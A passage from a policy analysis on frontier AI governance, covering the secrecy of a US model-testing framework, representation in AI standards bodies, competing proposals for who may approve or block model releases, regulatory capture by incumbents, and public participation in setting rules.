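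Twenty-eight organisations sent a letter on 9 September 2026 pressing for the framework's release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often sues the federal government, has filed a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework.

Secrecy keeps the tests from developers and attackers. It could also help protect the models, because a list of the organisations with early access would show thieves which ones to target. Developers may share less about an unreleased product if they fear that a competitor will read about it.

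These arguments may justify withholding the partners' names as well as the tests. They don't apply to the procedural rules or to the names of any companies that commented on the draft.

The lawsuit could lead a court to order the government to publish a redacted version. Under the Act, an agency can withhold properly classified material, trade secrets and some internal deliberations, but it must normally release whatever it can reasonably separate from them. The White House's position that a document needn't be published just because it is unclassified is harder to defend in court, where an agency has to name the exemption that applies. But such cases often take a year or more, and developers may have been through several reviews by then.

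The government consulted more widely on its guidance for benchmark tests than on the secret framework. NIST let anyone comment on the draft guidance. Companies can ignore that guidance at little risk, but the secret framework may affect when a company can launch its most important product.

### Countries outside the main powers

The voting members of CEN and CENELEC come from 34 countries: the 27 EU members, the United Kingdom, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, North Macedonia, Serbia and Turkey. A company in Kenya or Brazil that wants to sell recruitment software in the EU must comply with the AI Act, but its country's standards institute has no vote on the standards that would make compliance easier.

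The United States has no vote either. Its largest companies still have seats because their European offices let them join through the national institutes there. Almost a quarter of the business members that Corporate Europe Observatory identified worked for American companies. The lack of a vote therefore matters most to countries whose companies are too small to have a European office.

Even a country with a vote may not send anyone to meetings. If the November 2025 plenary had participants from 22 countries, at least 12 of the 34 voting countries had nobody registered there.

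SC 42, the international committee, is formally more equal. Any country's standards institute can apply to join, and Uganda's vote would count as much as China's. But the experts members assign to a project write the first draft. A country with no specialists to send can vote on the result two years later, after the others have settled the definitions and structure.

ISO publishes the list of SC 42's members, but attendance lists and minutes generally stay on the committee's closed platform. There is therefore little public evidence of which countries regularly send people, and almost none of which propose text. Members from Africa, Asia and Latin America are entitled to take part, but their presence on the list is not evidence that they do.

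Attempts to give European civil society more say can leave countries outside Europe with less. If CEN and CENELEC adopt an international standard and the Commission cites it, countries outside Europe will have voted on a text with legal effect in the EU. Corporate Europe Observatory doubted that JTC 21 should rely on ISO's work, because small firms, academics and civil society are even less represented there. But when JTC 21 wrote its own quality management standard instead of using ISO/IEC 42001, countries outside CEN and CENELEC had no vote on it.

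The governments that test models are an even smaller group. The network now called NAAIMES had ten founding members in 2024. Kenya was the only African member, and none came from Latin America or South Asia. Agreements within this network may affect how developers test frontier models before anything SC 42 publishes does, so the absence of large countries such as India and Brazil matters more than it would in a committee on terminology.

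### Evidence that someone changed the text

It is easier to show that large companies have more seats and staff than to show that they changed a particular clause. JTC 21 keeps its working drafts and minutes confidential, so outsiders usually can't tell who proposed a sentence or had one removed. The campaigners' count and the interviews don't show this either. Gornet concludes that large multinationals hold significant influence in the European standards bodies. The account of how those bodies work makes this plausible but doesn't document who made which amendments.

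The European Commission has no vote in JTC 21, but it has the clearest documented influence on the committee. The Commission decides which standards get legal effect, and JTC 21 wrote a new standard because the Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001. A consumer group that raised the same objection would have had to persuade a majority of the experts.

In the United States, the lobbying firm BGR could compare Executive Order 14409 with an earlier draft, so it is on record that the government's access period was shortened, but there is no record of how much David Sacks or the industry contributed to that change.

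The Code of Practice is easier to trace because the Commission published its drafts. The first, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The final Code doesn't include it among the four that every signatory must assess, although companies still have to consider whether their models pose other risks, including to fundamental rights. The change, which civil society groups had opposed, fits the complaint about privileged access, but the chairs may have decided for themselves that discrimination is mainly a problem of how companies use a model, which the rules on high-risk systems cover. Without full records of the workshops, it isn't possible to tell from the drafts which explanation is right.

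Participants can also influence a standard by keeping things out of it. Gornet found that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping their texts general, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that JTC 21 avoided interpreting human rights law. Sebastian Hallensleben, the committee's chair, acknowledged that standards tend to deal with processes more than outcomes, so a system could carry the EU's CE mark of conformity and still be biased. A vague standard suits a company that wants to design its own bias test, but it also suits a committee that can't agree, so vagueness alone isn't evidence of lobbying.

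More seats for civil society wouldn't necessarily solve this. If the committee treats the acceptable level of bias as a political question outside its remit, adding human rights experts might still not put a limit in the text. The company that builds the system would then choose the limit itself, subject to later decisions by an authority or a court.

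## Who should make these decisions?

All the main proposals for governing frontier models include some outside check on the developer, but they differ on whether anyone other than the developer should be able to stop a release.

### Developers decide, under public promises

Under the White House Accord, developers promise internal controls and outside audits but still decide whether to release a model. The Cato Institute gives this approach qualified support. It argues that rules written before any harm occurs tend to be too prescriptive, whereas companies that choose their own controls and auditors can adapt as models change. Audits would also leave evidence that a court could use after an accident to tell a reckless developer from one that had followed the best practice of the time.

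Cato also sees a weakness in the Accord, which binds only the companies that signed it. A new frontier developer could ignore it, and smaller firms had no say in rules that may one day apply to them. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, rejects self-regulation by big technology companies altogether, calling it "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

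Cato says courts might come to treat the commitments as industry custom and hold everyone to them, including newcomers. But someone would have to sue first, and Cato concedes that this would take time.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks existing law covers much of the problem. He suggested in September that developers would be liable for harm done by agents they had instructed, according to The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*. If he is right, even a company that has signed no agreement has a reason to be careful. But liability applies only after harm is done, so it offers little protection against an attack whose damage nobody could afford to compensate.

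### Government approval before release

In May 2026 more than 60 of President Trump's allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, wrote to him asking for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous models. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which the group Humans First organised. The signatories pointed out that governments strictly control nuclear materials and certify aircraft. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, because the people who would suffer from a bioweapon or an attack on a power grid never agreed to the risk.

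Fatima Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, mentions a similar plan that Anthropic published in June. The plan would let the government block models that fail its tests, or reverse their release.

The comparison with aircraft is weaker for testing. Aviation authorities use accepted methods to check a wing, but Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even hacking and weapons-related abilities. An official who has to approve a model without an accepted test has a lot of discretion, and could use it to favour one company over another.

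Supporters of approval can reply that the government already has this discretion, as the Fable 5 suspension showed, and that a statute could limit it. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order*, drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits all involve some mix of published criteria, public comment and records that courts or journalists can eventually review. An approval law for AI could require the same, whereas Executive Order 14409 leaves the most important judgements to an intelligence agency.

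Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a milder version, in which a developer would need a completed evaluation and a "greenlight" to get federal contracts. The requirement would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. A company that sold only to consumers could ignore it, so the group also wanted reporting duties under the Defense Production Act and, eventually, an office in the Commerce Department that could impose fines.

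Contracts also give an administration a way to punish a company it dislikes. To prevent this, the group suggested that reviewers recuse themselves when their part of government is in a legal or contract dispute with the developer. In June 2026 this rule might have kept Pentagon staff, including those at the NSA, from reviewing Anthropic's models. The group also wanted a public catalogue of test methods and findings, and audits by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress.

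### Assessors between the developer and the state

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts the aims of the executive order but objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models have crossed it. Without outside validation, nobody with the necessary expertise can catch a mistake.

Suppose the NSA's test gives a model credit for an attack that it had memorised from its training data. The NSA designed the test and would also apply the result, and the developer couldn't inspect the test or the result. An outside assessor who reran the test with new tasks might notice the error.

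The Federation wants the Pentagon to appoint assessors from among federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and a national security centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, the scheme for approving cloud services for federal use, in which outside assessors check a service before officials authorise it.

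Another layer of review takes time and money. The Federation of American Scientists replies that these centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This addresses the concern about money better than the concern about time, because an assessor would still have to fit its work into a government review of at most 30 days.

The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they depend on the Pentagon for income rather than on developers. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so a centre that kept telling the NSA its threshold was wrong would be criticising its own sponsor's agency. The proposal removes the conflict of interest that affects auditors paid by developers, but introduces a milder one with the state.

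The Federation's other request is easier to meet. It wants NIST to publish criteria, based on what an organisation does, for choosing the trusted partners that get early access to a model. A regional water company could then check whether it qualified, and attackers would learn nothing about the secret tests.

### OpenAI's federal framework

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would make a government test compulsory without giving the government a veto. It would have Congress turn the parts that the California, New York and Illinois laws share into federal law, then bar states from regulating the same risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism".

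CAISI would get a permanent legal basis. Once it had enough staff and expertise, it would test the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards but not "approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish CAISI's findings with its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

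This approach appeals because it would create a single set of national rules and leave no official able to hold up a product. Khan considers this a legitimate aim, but thinks that removing the only binding way to stop a release reduces safety.

Her most serious criticism is that the deadline would make the rule weakest when CAISI was busiest. If CAISI had enough staff to test two models at a time and four developers submitted models in the same month, two of the models could reach the public untested. She suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of letting a model through automatically when the deadline passes. A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year, which would have to cover the salaries of experts whom developers can pay more.

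OpenAI anticipates some of these objections. Its blueprint would phase in CAISI's duties and keep companies liable for severe harm. But liability can't undo a catastrophe, and the blueprint doesn't define "severe". Khan notes that four years after a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody had settled what counted as a reportable incident.

Timing also matters, because Congress can override state laws in a day, while CAISI may need years to develop its tests. OpenAI's text would displace state law only "with this comprehensive federal framework in place". That could mean either that Congress has passed the law or that CAISI can run the tests. Congress could resolve the ambiguity by keeping state laws in force until CAISI has completed its first evaluations.

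Khan also questions the plan to have CAISI certify private assessors. FedRAMP uses private assessors because the government can't check so many cloud services itself. But there are only about five frontier developers, so CAISI could test their models directly. Her argument applies less to the Federation's proposal, which uses assessors to catch the government's errors as well as to share its workload.

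### Regulators decide who may use what

Toh and Jain want regulators, not developers, to control access to models. They propose three tiers:

- **Learning:** models of limited ability that anyone may use anonymously and, where appropriate, download.
- **Exploration:** stronger models for research and business, with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as ability rises.
- **Frontier:** the most capable models, available only to approved organisations, which can't download the weights.

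A regulator would rate each model from 1 to 3 on its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the stakes of the field in which people use it (D), and its purpose and safety record (S). The highest rating determines the tier:

T = max(T<sub>C</sub>, T<sub>A</sub>, T<sub>D</sub>, T<sub>S</sub>)

A model that scores 2 on capability but 3 on autonomy therefore goes into the frontier tier. A developer couldn't get a lower tier by describing a hacking tool as educational.

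The case for the scheme is that a company's choice about who gets the best tools affects security and competition far beyond the company itself. Toh and Jain concede that the scheme would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands, that weights can leak and that some developers will publish them anyway. They answer that a broad middle tier and access for approved researchers would reduce the concentration, and that the scheme would reduce the spread of frontier models but not end it. But they give no numerical boundaries between the tiers. A regulator would face the same measurement problem that METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, and an error could shut out thousands of users.

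### One model under each proposal

Suppose an American developer finishes a closed model on day 0. The model scores just above the government's threshold for hacking skills, and the developer wants to sell it to the public with filters against misuse. A foreign developer will publish the weights of an equally capable model on day 120.

| Proposal | Who decides on the release | How fast | Published grounds | Appeal |
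|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The developer | At once, or after a review it agrees to | Its own safety framework | The developer needs none |
| Government approval | The government | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| Contract condition | The developer, which needs a greenlight for federal contracts | No set deadline | Public catalogue of methods and findings | No set procedure |
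| Outside assessors | The developer; agencies decide whether the model is covered | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Criteria for partners, but not the threshold | No right under the order, though the assessor gives a second opinion |
| OpenAI's framework | The developer, after CAISI's test | By a deadline set in law | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | The developer needs none |
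| Tiers of access | A regulator | No set deadline | Criteria for each tier | No set procedure |

Under voluntary commitments, the developer could release the model on day 1. If it agreed to the full government review, trusted partners would get the model on day 30 and have 90 days to repair their systems before the open model arrived.

A system of government approval might be much slower. If officials took 150 days, the open model would come out 30 days before the decision, and attackers might have a tool that American defenders couldn't use. A refusal would create the same risk unless the government could also stop the foreign developer. An approval law would need a deadline well short of 120 days, or early access for defenders while officials decide.

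Under the contract condition, a developer with large federal contracts would wait for the greenlight, while one without any could go ahead. The proposal could also miss the developer of the open model, even if that developer were American. If it had spent $60 million on training and earned $200 million a year, it would be below both thresholds, although nobody could recall its model after release. In August, Ferguson observed that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If costs are falling, thresholds based on spending will miss more developers like this one over time.

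Outside assessors would be most useful for a borderline model like this one, because a small scoring error could change whether the government treats it as covered. They would matter less for a model far above the threshold.

Now suppose OpenAI's framework sets a 45-day deadline, and CAISI reports on day 40 that the filters are easy to bypass. The developer could publish its disagreement and release the model on day 45. If CAISI hadn't finished by then, the developer could release the model with no findings to publish. With a 30-day extension, CAISI would have until day 75, still 45 days before the open model.

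Under Toh and Jain's scheme, the regulator would probably put the model in the frontier tier, so only approved organisations could use it. After day 120, anyone could download an equivalent model, so the restriction would protect the public much less.

A developer that lost under the approval or tier system would want to appeal, but a six-month court case would be of little use when a rival is four months behind. Any appeal would have to finish within days or weeks. People who object to a release would have even less recourse. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a hospital could read that a model's filters were weak and still have no way to stop the launch.

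### Rules that help incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out.

Safety rules can favor large companies when the cost of compliance is fixed. If every frontier developer had to spend $20 million a year on tests and audits, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 40% for a start-up with $50 million. The large company might welcome the rule if it kept out a rival that would have taken $200 million of its sales. Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026), an opinion column, makes this argument about OpenAI and Anthropic, which can pay for lawyers and auditors when "three guys in a garage" can't.

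Thresholds that exempt small firms weaken the argument but don't remove it. Khan compares the audits and tests in OpenAI's blueprint to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches when it tries to enter the frontier tier. How much these requirements protect incumbents depends on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the audits and tests.

Ferguson gave a similar warning on 15 September, speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic. He said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Days earlier, Dario Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver" so that rivals could discuss safety and slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes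 the companies' request as a broad exemption.

The scope of an antitrust exemption matters, because rivals that agree on how fast to develop models could also agree, openly or not, to compete less. OpenAI's chief lobbyist thought companies didn't need a waiver to talk about safety, and several antitrust experts thought existing law already allowed coordination against catastrophic risks. If they are right, the case for an exemption is weak, though that doesn't show that Amodei's motive was commercial. Critics such as Aidan Gomez, who objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies", also have interests, since Gomez co-founded a competitor, Cohere.

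Weak rules can serve incumbents just as well. A company gains if a mild federal law replaces a stricter state law, or if customers treat a government test that the company helped design as a sign of safety. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop some of its measures with the developers and rely partly on their data. Khan warns that a neutral law built on industry benchmarks is "in effect, an industry regime". She proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and letting the public body write the final version.

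Critics can therefore call both Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans self-interested, but for opposite reasons. The government veto in Anthropic's plan could keep out its rivals, while the test without a veto in OpenAI's plan could spare it a stricter law. Since critics can accuse either company, the accusation alone is weak evidence of what a rule would do, and it would be better to judge the rule by its effects.

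| What to check | If the rule mainly raises rivals' costs | If the rule is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule to past releases | It would have stopped newcomers but not equally risky models from incumbents | It would have changed almost no release |
| Add fee relief for small firms | Incumbents lose interest in the rule | Incumbents still support it |
| Add a power to block releases | Incumbents accept it if they expect to pass | Incumbents withdraw their support |
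| Watch the market afterwards | Fewer new firms reach the frontier, while incumbents carry on as before | Everyone carries on as before, including with dangerous models |

None of these checks is conclusive. An incumbent may oppose fee relief because it thinks small developers are dangerous, and fewer firms may reach the frontier because chips have become more expensive. But the checks are practical, and the market already has a rough baseline. In August, Ferguson called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to new releases almost every week. A rule that slowed all developers of dangerous models by about the same amount would probably be working as intended.

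### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public directly for rules on how models should behave, but not on when to release them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants voted on one another's suggestions and could add their own, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public put more weight on impartiality and the needs of people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests and was about as good at maths and language. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to the constitution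 for its Claude 3 models.

In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in several countries how its models should respond to contentious requests. Their views mostly matched its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't.

The participants had some effect in both cases, but the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt. A public body could run such a process on release policy. Members of the public can't easily tell whether a hacking test has a faulty scorer, but they can judge whether a bank should get a model before a hospital does, or how much delay they would accept for a lower risk of attack.

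It would have to do so before a particular model is ready. A three-month panel would use up most of the four-month lead in the invented case, so it would be better suited to setting general rules than to deciding on each release.
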